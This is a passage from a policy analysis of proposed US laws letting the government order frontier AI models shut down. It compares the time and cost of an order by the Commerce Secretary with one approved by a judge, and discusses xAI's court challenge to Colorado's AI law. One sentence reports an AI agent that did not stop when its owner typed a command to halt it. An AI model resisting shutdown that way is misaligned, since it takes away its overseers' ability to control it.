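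Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the proposals became stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills: the revised FRONTIER Act, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The public would then be protected while officials decided, and the burden of delay would fall on the developer. The government would still need an emergency power for faults found after approval, as happened with Fable 5.

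An order also works only if the company is able to obey it. A separate House proposal would require developers to maintain the technical ability to cut off users and shut a model down completely. Benjamin Brown's failed attempt to stop his AI agent with a typed command suggests that this requirement is worth having. Defying an emergency shutdown order would carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

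### One incident, two routes

Suppose an evaluator finds that a popular model, which runs only on its developer's servers, will help almost anyone write software that disables hospital computers. Criminals have also learned of the method. The evaluator takes the full 72 hours to report it. All the other times in the table are assumptions.

| Step | Secretary's order without notice | Judge's order |
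|---|---|---|
| Evaluator reports to the department | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Department checks the finding (assumed) | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Department writes the order or court papers (assumed) | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Judge hears the case and rules (assumed) | None | 72 hours |
| Company switches the feature off (assumed) | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Total | 4.75 days | 9.25 days |

Going through a judge takes 4.5 days longer. If the harm doubles every three days, that delay makes the total about 2.8 times as large. But a court can move faster. If the department filed after 24 hours and a judge ruled 12 hours later, the extra delay would be one day and the total harm would be about 1.3 times as large.

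The evaluator's report takes up 63% of the time in the Secretary's route. Requiring a phone call within 24 hours would save two days on either route, more than the government would save by bypassing a judge who rules quickly. Lawmakers have argued far more about who signs the order than about this deadline, although the deadline would be easier to change.

Now suppose there is only a 10% chance that the evaluator is right. If the alarm is false, the Secretary's order keeps the feature off for 14 days, until the company's request to lift it succeeds. Assume, generously, that a judge would spot every false alarm and refuse the order. With C as the daily cost of a shutdown and H as the daily harm from a real danger, the Secretary's route is better if

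0.1 × 4.5 × H > 0.9 × 14 × C,

which means that H has to be more than 28 times C. If a shutdown costs $20 million a day, the danger must threaten at least $560 million of harm a day. Against the faster judge, the figure rises to about $2.5 billion. A real catastrophe could exceed either amount, but many smaller incidents would not.

### Whether a judge should approve the order first

Cimino compared Anthropic's draft to workplace safety law, under which US officials ask a court to stop an imminent danger. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers but a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent, so the government should block the model first and argue later. He also noted that a judge can grant a workplace order without notice. US mining law already works the way he prefers, since an inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order miners out of the area.

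The main argument for involving a judge is to guard against abuse. The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee who, under the FRONTIER Act, must consult the department's AI security chief but can ignore the advice. A judge who had heard both sides might have caught the Pentagon's mistake about Claude before the supply chain designation took effect.

A judge who hears only the government offers much less protection than one who hears both sides, as the DEBT Box freeze showed. In an AI emergency, the evidence would be even harder to check overnight. Anthropic's draft would ask a generalist judge to reassess that evidence from scratch, without giving extra weight to people who had tested the model.

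Lawmakers could combine the two bills by letting the Secretary's order take effect at once but lapse after seven days unless a judge who had heard both sides extended it. That would keep the faster start and, in the example, halve the cost of a false alarm, so the order would be worthwhile at $280 million of harm a day instead of $560 million. The judge could also appoint an expert to repeat the evaluator's test during that week. This seems better than either bill for a model the company runs on its own servers, because a mistaken shutdown is fairly easy to reverse.

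### When a court suspends the law

Companies can also use emergency procedures against the laws that regulate them. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI challenged it in federal court on 9 April, partly on free-speech grounds, and the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side.

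On 27 April, a magistrate judge granted a joint request from xAI and Colorado's attorney general to halt enforcement until after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. The suspension took 18 days and came before the law took effect. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and the state had agreed to the pause while legislators worked on changes, so the order is weak evidence of how a contested case would end. In May, the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027.

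A company that received an order under the FRONTIER Act could try something similar. It could not immediately dispute the Secretary's evidence in court, but it could claim that section 8 was unconstitutional, perhaps as a prior restraint, and ask for a temporary restraining order against it. If a judge granted one, the government might be unable to stop the model, because section 8 would have ruled out using its other powers on the same grounds. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that restores the older powers whenever a court suspends the new one.
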